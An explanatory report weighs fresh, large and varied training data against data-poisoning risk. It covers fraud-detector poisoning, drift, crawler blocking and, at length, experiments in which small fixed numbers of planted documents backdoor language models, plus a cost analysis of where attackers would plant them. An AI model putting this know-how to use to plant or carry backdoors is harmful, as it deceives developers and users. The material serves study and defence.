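# Fresh, large and varied training data against the risk of tampering: how organisations weigh the two

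## How training data is gathered and how it can be tampered with

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. A model that detects bank fraud learns from past payments, each marked legitimate or fraudulent, and a language model learns from text. Organisations usually want this data to be recent, plentiful and drawn from many sources, because a model trained on old or narrow data makes more mistakes once conditions change. But outsiders can also reach data of this kind. Someone who alters or plants examples before training, which researchers call data poisoning, can change how the finished model behaves.

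Fraud detection clearly shows the conflict between fresh data and the risk of tampering. The payments company Stripe runs a fraud screen named Radar. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023, puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and describes a shift from simple use of stolen cards towards a mix that includes rapid card testing. The team has to keep up with such changes, and in 2018 Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* carried the company's announcement that it trained and evaluated new models daily. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe's current documentation, Radar learns from new purchase patterns and from payments that merchants report as fraudulent. A team like this must therefore train on recent payments, including some made by fraudsters. A fraud that a bank catches gives the next model a correct example, but one that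 nobody notices stays in the records as an honest payment, so the model learns to treat similar payments as honest.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much a thief could steal by tampering with the data used to retrain a bank's fraud detector. The study added synthetic frauds to more than a million real transfers from an Italian bank. It then simulated two months in which an attacker controlled thirty customers' accounts while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. An attacker with partial or no knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on how much he knew, how greedy he was and the type of detector. An attacker with full knowledge stole up to about €1 million. In the limited-knowledge runs, the planted transfers made up only about 1.1 to 2.4 of every 10,000 transactions, and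 the thefts reached these amounts even though the detectors eventually caught a fraud against 53 to 91 per cent of the victims. Retraining weekly rather than fortnightly made no substantial difference.

These thefts were simulated, and the attacker needed malware on the victims' devices and a set of real bank transfers to practise on, which the researchers admit is hard to get. If the bank stopped retraining to avoid the risk, it would miss new kinds of fraud. Official guidance in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly with other security agencies, recommends both authoritative sources and regular updating.

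### Stages of training and routes into it

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Data can affect these weights at several stages. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and trains on a very large general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set chosen for a task, such as a company's past replies to customers. In preference tuning, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to favour the higher-rated ones. Live learning means repeatedly updating a deployed model from its own traffic or its users' reactions.

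A bank trains its fraud detector, a comparatively small model, on a table of transactions and keeps retraining it as new ones arrive, which is close to pure live learning. Microsoft planned a similar approach for Tay, a chatbot that was meant to pick up language from its users but picked up offensive statements instead. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of research on data poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) count Tay among the cases in which tampering has already happened in practice.

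Tampering at an early stage of training can persist through the later ones. A company that downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on its own clean data still depends on what went into the pretraining. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers on clean data. A company that pays an outside firm to do the training takes a larger risk, because that firm can tamper with the model even if the data is clean.

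Data arrives at these stages by four main routes.

| Route | What arrives | Outsiders who can alter or plant data |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Text and images that a program copies from public sites | Anyone who can edit a page or gain control of the site that hosts it |
| Users and live traffic | Transactions, conversations, clicks, ratings | Any user, and anyone who takes over a user's account |
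| Bought or shared datasets | Files from vendors, partners or research groups | The supplier, its contractors, and anyone who can reach the supplier's own sources |
| Machine-generated data | Examples that a program or another model produces | Anyone who tampered with the generating model or with the data behind it |

A single route can supply more than one stage. Customer conversations, for instance, can feed fine-tuning or preference tuning as well as live learning. Machine-generated data can carry over tampering from the data it is made from, though it looks like the safest of the four routes because no stranger writes it. Paladini and colleagues used such data to defend a fraud detector. They altered honest transfers at random to make artificial frauds, then trained the detector on these, labelled as fraud. In most of the limited-knowledge settings, this cut the average sum stolen by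 32 to 96 per cent or stopped the attack outright, while false alarms rose by 13 to 83 per cent. The method assumes that the original transfers were clean. Paladini and colleagues think a bank can meet this assumption by having experts inspect the transfers by hand.

### Freshness, size and variety

People who ask for "more and better data" are often asking for at least three things: fresher data, more of it, and more variety. Each gives different outsiders a chance to tamper with the data.

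Freshness is how recent the data is when the model trained on it goes into use. Data that was a week old at training is no longer fresh if the model launches a year later. Fresh data can contain tampering by outsiders that nobody has yet had time to discover. It can also be too recent to label reliably. A bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks afterwards, when customers report charges they did not make. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model's performance. A model trained on last week's payments is therefore trained partly on guesses about which ones were fraudulent.

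Some systems go further in favouring recent data. The detectors in the Milan simulation gave each transfer a weight of e^(−t/k), where t is its age in hours at retraining and k is 4,380 hours, or half a year. A new transfer has a weight of 1, one from six months ago about 0.37, and one from a year ago about 0.14. This is a sensible way to follow changes in customers' spending, but it gives the most influence to the transfers that the bank has had the least time to check.

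Size is the number of examples. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds, which is not many once they are split by type, so fraud teams want very large sets. But staff cannot read millions of records, and an organisation collecting on that scale usually has to take data from people it has no relationship with. Planted examples can still work in a large set. In 2025 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of very different sizes.

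Variety is the range of sources and situations that the data covers. Each new source brings its own contributors, administrators and suppliers, and the organisation's protection then depends partly on their security habits. Radar learns from businesses across Stripe's network, and a merchant who reports a payment as fraudulent supplies a label, the tag that gives the model the right answer for an example. These labels are valuable because the merchant may know things about the customer that Stripe cannot see. However, a dishonest merchant, or someone with a stolen merchant account, could in principle supply false ones.

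Training data can be fresh, large or varied without being all three. A ten-year archive from a single bank is large but narrow and mostly stale. Yesterday's log from forty small shops is fresh and varied but tiny.

### Tampering and drift

Tampering means deliberately altering or planting training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. Drift is a non-malicious change over time in the data a model receives, which makes an older model less accurate. Drift is the main reason for wanting fresh data, but it is hard to tell apart from tampering because both appear as new data that differs from the old.

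The problem is acute in malware detection. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware classifiers, describes how malware authors submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. Without retraining, a classifier therefore gets steadily worse, and the usual remedy is to have experts label new samples from time to time and retrain it on them. NIST points out that malware authors can also send files to the services from which defenders collect those samples. Operators of industrial plants also retrain their attack detectors on current sensor readings, because the readings drift. An attacker who can imitate a faulty sensor during retraining may get the detector to accept a later attack as normal.

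Solozobov distinguishes three forms of drift. Here, X is what the bank can see of a transaction (amount, time, recipient), and Y is whether the transaction is fraudulent.

- P(X) changes when customers take up new habits, such as shopping abroad.
- P(Y) changes when fraud as a whole becomes more or less common.
- P(Y|X), the probability that a transaction with a given appearance is fraud, changes when thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases.

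The bank can observe a change in P(X) at once. A change in P(Y|X) alone is invisible until customers complain, because the transactions look the same as before. Fraudsters who copy their victims' habits try to cause this second kind of change. Solozobov tested detection on about 590,000 transactions with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without labels detected the drift in every window when the visible features had changed, and never when they had not. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the second result hardly depends on the experiment, because no method that looks only at X can detect a change that leaves P(X) the same.

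A drift alarm does not work as a tampering alarm. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports trials in which researchers poisoned network traffic data from internet-connected devices and checked whether a standard drift detector's alarms coincided with the poisoned samples. When they reversed labels, none did. When they added noise at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample for the undefended model. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, add that attackers can target the drift detector as well as the classifier, and that attacks designed for the classifier affect the detector differently. An operator can learn from a drift alarm that the data has changed, but not whether it is safe to retrain on the new data.

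### What attackers want from tampering

Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. In early research on spam filters, attackers sent spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence, so that the filter blocked too much legitimate mail to be useful. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate. It is fairly easy to notice because the usual measures of accuracy fall.

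A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen cases, such as the thirty bank customers, and leaves its other answers unchanged. A detector can be wrong about all thirty while its average score over 50,000 customers barely moves. Paladini and colleagues warn that a patient attacker may go so slowly that the bank would need data from a long period to see any decline. NIST describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

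A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. In 2017 researchers showed that they could make an image classifier assign any picture with a certain small mark to a class they chose, while it classified pictures without the mark as usual. Ordinary tests miss this because the test pictures do not contain the mark. Because the behaviour depends on a cue, the attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the model's input. Access to the input may be difficult to get for a private system, but anyone can enter text into a public chatbot.

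None of these aims requires control over the labels. Cinà and colleagues and NIST both treat control over labels as a separate capability that an attacker may or may not have. In the fraud simulation the attacker didn't have it, and the bank's own system attached the wrong label every time.

### Misleading a model without changing it

The effects of tampering with training data last until someone retrains the model or goes back to an earlier version, and they can reach users who never saw the planted data. Deceiving a model that is already in use normally has a briefer effect, because the model's weights don't change. For example, if a language model reads a web page to answer a question, it may follow instructions that somebody has hidden there. NIST classes this as indirect prompt injection, and the effect normally ends when the page is no longer in the model's context. The effect of an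 evasion attack, which uses an input crafted to fool a finished classifier, ends once the classifier has given its answer.

Evasion can become poisoning when an organisation trains on its own traffic. A fraudulent transfer that gets past a bank's detector is evasion, but it becomes poisoning if the bank later retrains the detector on that transfer. The attacker does not need to break into the bank's systems. Misleading text in a chatbot's logs can also become poisoning if the company later uses it for fine-tuning.

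### Integrity, provenance and what a hash proves

Integrity means that nobody without authority has changed the data since the organisation accepted it. (NIST and Cinà and colleagues use "integrity violations" differently, to mean attacks that make the model give the attacker's preferred output.) Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

The standard tool for checking integrity is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. With the common SHA-256 method, for example:

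`hello` → `2cf24dba…`  `Hello` → `185f8db3…`

A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one letter to a capital produces an entirely different code. An organisation can store a dataset's hash on the day it accepts the data and recompute it on the day of training. If the two match, it can be confident that the file hasn't changed. It needs to keep the stored hash where an intruder can't reach it, because an intruder who could would be able to replace both the file and the hash.

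A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was first hashed. If the contents were false from the start, or somebody tampered with them before the first hash, the file will still pass every later check. The stolen transfers in the Milan simulation would also pass, because nobody altered the records after the bank wrote them. Their provenance would look sound too, since each record has a real account, a real amount, and the right date and time, and omits only the fact that the customer did not send the money.

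## What fresh, large and varied data is worth to a business

Most protections against tampering reduce the freshness, size or variety of the data. A bank that waits a month before training on new transfers works with data that is at least a month old, and a company that accepts text only from publishers it knows gets less text, and less varied text. Whether such a protection is worthwhile depends on how much worse the model gets without the missing data. In advertising, a delay of a few hours makes a model measurably worse. A model that answers questions about mathematics does about as well with text that is years old as with new text.

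### How quickly models age

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built to recommend content and choose advertisements. The system trains continuously. It matches each user's clicks with a record of what the user saw, updates one copy of the model on the result, and sends the changes every few minutes to the copy that serves users.

To measure how much the interval matters, the engineers used seven days of public click records from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then worked through the last two in blocks, testing the model on each block before training on it. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

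A model that stopped learning after the fifth day scored about 79.4 per cent. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, updating hourly to 79.78, and updating every half hour to 79.80. Five-hourly updates achieved about two-thirds of the total gain, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. On these records, a team that spent five hours checking its data would give up about 0.14 points compared with a team that updated every half hour.

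ByteDance also tested one of its advertising models live. The continuously trained version had an AUC 14 to 18 per cent higher than the batch-trained version on each of seven days. That gain is far larger than the Criteo records would suggest. The paper doesn't give the batch model's retraining schedule or the revenue from the gain, so readers can't work out from it what an hour's delay costs.

Some parts of the model can be updated less often than others. Monolith refreshes its entries for individual users and items within minutes, but it refreshes the network that all users share only once a day, and Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from this. They also back up the model only once a day, so if one of 1,000 servers fails, the system loses a day's updates for about 15,000 of its 15 million daily users. They observed almost no loss of quality when this happened. Holding back the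 shared network for a day of checks might therefore do little harm to quality, even where holding back the whole model would do noticeable harm.

Fraud and malware detectors also become outdated quickly, because criminals adapt to them. But a fraud team probably gains less from its newest data than an advertiser does, because most clicks come soon after the ad appears, while reliable fraud labels arrive much later.

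Language models go out of date more slowly, at a rate that depends on which stage of training used the old data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks drawn from news, Twitter and science, and tested it on material from different years. On average, the score fell by 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test, and by 2.84 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test (5.63 on one of the news tasks).

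Fine-tuning on current examples did not fully make up for old pretraining text, but most of the loss in performance from ageing data came from the fine-tuning data. This helps a cautious company, because a fine-tuning set is much smaller and staff can inspect more of it. The result may not carry over unchanged to today's much larger models. In a model of only 20 million parameters, the pretraining effect was almost zero, at 0.08 points a year. This suggests that larger models are more sensitive to the age of their pretraining text, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

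*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) studied regular updating on a larger scale. It used 114 snapshots, dated May 2013 to July 2024, of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the earliest snapshot, then gave it a fixed amount of further training on each later one. For comparison, they also trained models from scratch at roughly two-year intervals in the series.

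The measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of log P)

Here P is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The table compares a model trained only on each new snapshot with one trained on the whole period. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores, and a higher figure means worse prediction.

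| Text | Perplexity on text from the time of the latest update | Perplexity on later text |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −1% | +16% |
| News sites | 0% | +10% |
| Wikipedia pages | +2% | +6% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +5% | +15% |
| Manuals for PyTorch, a newer software library | 0% | +19% |
| Manuals for NumPy, an older software library | +7% | +7% |
| Mathematics questions | +3% | +1% |

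The averages cover different periods, so they show how the subjects rank but not yearly rates. The model became much worse at predicting PyTorch manuals written after its last update, but no worse at predicting NumPy manuals or mathematics.

A model trained only on new snapshots also became worse at predicting older ones, and its perplexity on earlier web pages ended up about 9 per cent higher than the comparison model's. The remedy was replay, or mixing old data into each update. With half of each update drawn from older snapshots and a gradually falling learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training), the model roughly matched the series of retrained models on general web text. It trained on 440 billion tokens, compared with 1.16 trillion for the whole series, and so used 2.6 times less computing. Replay improved prediction of current mathematics questions by about 4 per cent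 but worsened prediction of current PyTorch manuals by about 3 per cent. For a slow-moving subject, then, a developer can fill half of every update with older text, in which any tampering has had years to come to light, and the model may even improve.

On 22 general tests of knowledge and language, the updated models scored between 48.8 and 50.1, against 50.6 for the model retrained on everything. Scores like these make monthly updates hard to justify. A business has a better case for them if its users ask about recent software or current events, but even then it may be able to supply current documents when the model answers instead of updating its weights.

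### How much text is left

Larger models need more text to make use of their additional weights. If a developer enlarges a model without adding text, the extra weights soon bring little improvement, and the same computing power would achieve more with a smaller model and more text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND operations. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6). A developer with 100 times as much computing power therefore wants about ten times as much text.

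In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate how long the supply of training data can last. In their 2024 revision for the research institute Epoch AI, they multiplied some 250 billion pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of text per page and divided by four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text good enough to train on. After also allowing for developers using the same text several times, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

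The largest known training sets then held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and the typical size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On these trends, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or about a year earlier if they trained on more text than the 20-token rule requires. The exact year is very uncertain, because the forecast extends growth rates measured up to 2024 and relies on a stock estimate whose upper bound is 16 times its lower one. The forecast also matters mainly to developers of the largest general models, since a bank training a model to detect fraud, for example, would run out of confirmed fraud cases long before it ran out of web text.

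Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by repeating it. Villalobos and colleagues summarise experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in which repeating text or adding computer code made up for a cut of as much as 75 per cent in the text available. The model learns less from each further pass. Across many passes, repetition made a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its actual size. Villalobos and colleagues assume no more than five times in their forecast, because higher values would take an impractical number of passes.

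In another experiment that the forecast draws on, Marion and colleagues (2023) got their best results after cutting Common Crawl text to about a tenth of its original size, and found that using the rest was no better than repeating the best tenth. A developer who can check only part of the available text may therefore lose less than one would expect from the raw token count, because it can repeat the part it has checked. In the same work, however, tripling the dataset helped more than pruning it.

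### Which sources matter

Longpre and colleagues also tested variety in their 2023 experiments. They sorted the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, into nine groups. They then trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on all nine groups, and nine more models on the same data with a different group left out each time. They fine-tuned all the models in the same way and tested them on questions from 27 datasets.

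| Group left out | Share of the full collection | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb, a second web collection | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 |

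Volume explains only part of this. Code and mathematics made up almost three times as much of the collection as books, yet leaving them out barely lowered scores, perhaps because few of the questions required either. Broad sources also made up for missing specialised ones. Leaving out Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9, while leaving out the academic papers raised them by 2.2. The experimenters trained only one model for each row, so the smallest differences may be noise, but the loss from removing the open web is too large to dismiss. This is a problem for security because the most valuable source in the experiment was also one that many strangers can write to.

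Training on less of the open web can give better results, though. When the team used an automatic quality score to discard the worst 9 per cent of C4, a cleaned Common Crawl dataset, average scores rose by 2.5 per cent. Discarding more than half of C4 still left the average 0.7 per cent above that of the unfiltered version, although scores on questions about books fell by 6.7 per cent. Filtering out offensive text lowered the average, by 2.7 per cent at the strictest setting, which removed 39 per cent of the data.

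### Sites that close to crawlers

Developers who want varied data now also face website owners who refuse to supply it. An owner can publish a file named robots.txt specifying which parts of the site may be visited by crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but research from 2025 found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind C4 and two other large web datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI training data comes from. In mid-2023, sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler supplied about 1 per cent of the tokens. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and for news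 sites in that group it reached nearly 45 per cent. Terms of service restricted 45 to 55 per cent of all tokens in some way, though most crawlers ignore these terms.

Later counts show the same pattern. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in September 2025, rising to 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. Blocking also varies by industry. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60 per cent of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the largest retailers, presumably because retailers want chatbots to know their products while newspapers sell the text itself.

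Publishers also get few visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 data from Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700, and Anthropic's about 73,000. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers.

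Some sites that turn other crawlers away, such as the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, admit OpenAI's under licensing agreements, so a rich developer can buy back some of the variety that a poorer one loses. Old copies of closed sites also remain available, because Common Crawl applies a site's rules only when it visits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, over 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. A developer who uses the archive can keep this old text but gets nothing new from these sites, and so loses freshness as well as variety.

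### Whether the remaining web is less reliable

If careful publishers withdraw their text from AI training and careless ones do not, the text that remains could become less trustworthy. There is good evidence that the two groups' stated rules differ. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 per cent in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap: 55.4 per cent of outlets with high factual standards blocked OpenAI's training crawler, against 3.7 per cent of those with low standards. The two studies are not fully independent, because both took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

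Actual refusals differ less. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of the reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of the misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic-related name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 per cent. The researchers did not examine any training data, so their results describe what crawlers may take but not what developers train on.

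Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn. The share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent, while the shares from strongly partisan sites rose on both the left and the right. This fits the theory, but a comparison of two dates cannot separate the effect of blocking from other changes in the web or in Common Crawl, and most of the blocking began only in mid-2023. However, the share of FineWeb text that an automatic grader rated as educational rose, from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since.

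Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how a model is affected when websites bar AI crawlers, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and another on the same data minus every site that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. The full-data model averaged 42.5 per cent on ten general tests and the restricted model 42.8 per cent. A third model, which also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6 per cent. The restricted model scored more than five points higher than the full-data model on one of the ten tests, so small differences on single tests mean little. The averages give no sign that excluding these sites harmed general knowledge.

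The restricted model did worse in narrower areas, namely facts from tables and lists, and questions that present altered facts to mislead it. In a separate experiment, adding the blocked medical sites late in training noticeably improved medical knowledge. A hospital supplier therefore has more reason to pay for closed sources than a company that wants a general assistant.

These findings weaken the 2023 case for gathering as many sources as possible, at least where sources overlap. They also suggest that fresh news is worth less in pretraining than publishers and developers tend to assume. Removing the news publishers caused no drop in performance, even on questions about political claims or about facts that had changed over time. In the consent audit, news sites supplied nearly 40 per cent of the tokens from C4's largest sites, yet fewer than 1 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations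 were about news. That sample came from a site with a technical audience and may not represent ordinary users.

Fan and colleagues attribute the small effect of removing news partly to other sites republishing the articles. In the full dataset, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page, compared with 0.267 per cent in the restricted dataset. Removing the newspaper itself left about three-quarters of the overlap in place. Republication protects the model's knowledge but weakens provenance, because the developer now gets the article from a republisher who could have changed it.

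None of these studies measured how easily an outsider could tamper with the remaining sites. Tampering may be easy even on a reputable site, such as a forum that lets anyone post, and hard on one with poor factual standards. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, 19.4 per cent of the 2,000 largest sources consisted mainly of users' contributions, compared with 15.1 per cent of a random sample. Forums and social media were among the sites driving the new restrictions, so some of the text that developers are losing comes from sites where strangers could already post.

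## Why a larger dataset does not dilute tampering

Many businesses assume that a few bad documents have little effect in a large enough dataset. If an outsider plants 250 pages among 150 million, the model trains on about 600,000 clean pages for each planted one, so it seems reasonable to expect the clean pages to outweigh the planted ones. By this reasoning, collecting more data also makes a company safer, and some official guidance recommends adding clean data for that reason.

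For damage to a model's overall quality, the assumption is broadly right. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether their pretraining text contained random corruption. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

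Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share of the text, and C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. If a were 1, mixing the same corrupted documents into ten times as much clean text would cut Δ to about a tenth.

A backdoor, however, can work without affecting overall quality. In the experiments that tested dilution directly, extra clean text gave almost no protection against backdoors.

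### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what were then the largest pretraining experiments on tampering. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training set was more than 20 times the size of the smallest model's. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

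The planted documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain cue. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the cue, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the cue raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that level the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

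The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training set and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both models.

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the team also tried to make a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, planting between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples. Success rates were similar once models had been trained on the same number of planted examples, although those in the runs with lower percentages had by then been trained on much more clean text.

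Another test started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its training. All three learned the backdoor after four batches (the groups of examples used for each adjustment of the weights) made up entirely of planted examples. The last copy had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this did not protect it.

Those four batches held about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the number an attacker needs varies by setting. Souly and colleagues found that planted examples were less effective when densely packed, and suspect that a model must make a certain number of separate adjustments in response to them. They claim that the number of examples an attacker needs hardly changes as the dataset grows.

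### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a cue. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples. A formula fitted to the results expresses this:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and k is the number of planted examples. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so these figures mainly illustrate how weak the effect of dataset size was.

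They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, this time to switch languages. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor worked more than 80 per cent of the time once the set contained between 50 and 90 planted examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest set and 0.09 per cent of the largest. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of planted examples needed in a set of 1,000 from 20 to 90.

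A later experiment with different data needed a similar number of tampered examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90 per cent after tampering with 90 examples, which is 2 per cent of the 4,500 refusal examples in a fine-tuning set of 24,500.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written these lists under an instruction to answer everything in German, and each request for a list included the same user name. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a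 question included the name, and never if it did not.

Extra training time did not explain this. Training for just as long on the 5,000 planted lists alone produced no German answers, and with twenty times as many planted lists, at most 4 per cent of answers were in German. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Trained with 500 mislabelled pictures, it misread 9.8 per cent of test pictures that carried a certain mark. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without the mark, it misread 60.5 per cent.

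Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast is responsible. If every example combines the same task with the same cue, the model cannot learn which of the two goes with the strange behaviour. Adding clean examples of the same task without the cue teaches the model to link the behaviour to the cue. Clean data on unrelated tasks weakened the backdoor somewhat, and the backdoor required a minimum number of planted examples in any case.

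The planted lists made up nearly 5 per cent of the largest mixture, a far greater share than anyone is likely to achieve in a web crawl, so the result matters more to a company that mixes a contractor's examples with similar ones of its own. If the company tests the contractor's examples by training on them alone, it may find nothing wrong, and the backdoor may appear only after the company adds its own clean data.

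### What a fixed count does to the attacker's costs

Suppose each planted document has L tokens and costs the attacker c, and the training set has D tokens. If the attack needs a fixed share s of the data, then

cost = c × s × D / L

and the cost grows in step with the dataset. If the attack needs a fixed count k, then

cost = c × k

and the size of the dataset drops out. The table uses the 1,680 tokens that a planted document averaged in the pretraining experiments.

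| Training set | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents needed for a fixed count | Share of the set that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens (the largest known sets in 2024) | 8.9 million | 250 | 0.0000028% |

At a hypothetical price of €1 per document, an attack that requires a fixed share of the dataset would cost about €7,100 on the smallest set and €8.9 million on the largest. An attack that requires a fixed number of documents would cost €250 on either, if 250 documents are still enough at 15 trillion tokens, which nobody has tested.

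A larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant documents. Suppose outsiders can write to one document in every hundred, and planted documents are as long as honest ones. The smallest set then has about 71,000 documents that outsiders can write to, and the attacker has to control one in 290 of them. The largest has about 89 million, and the attacker has to control only one in 360,000. The attacker can then ignore every well-defended site and look for the few hundred that are easiest to tamper with.

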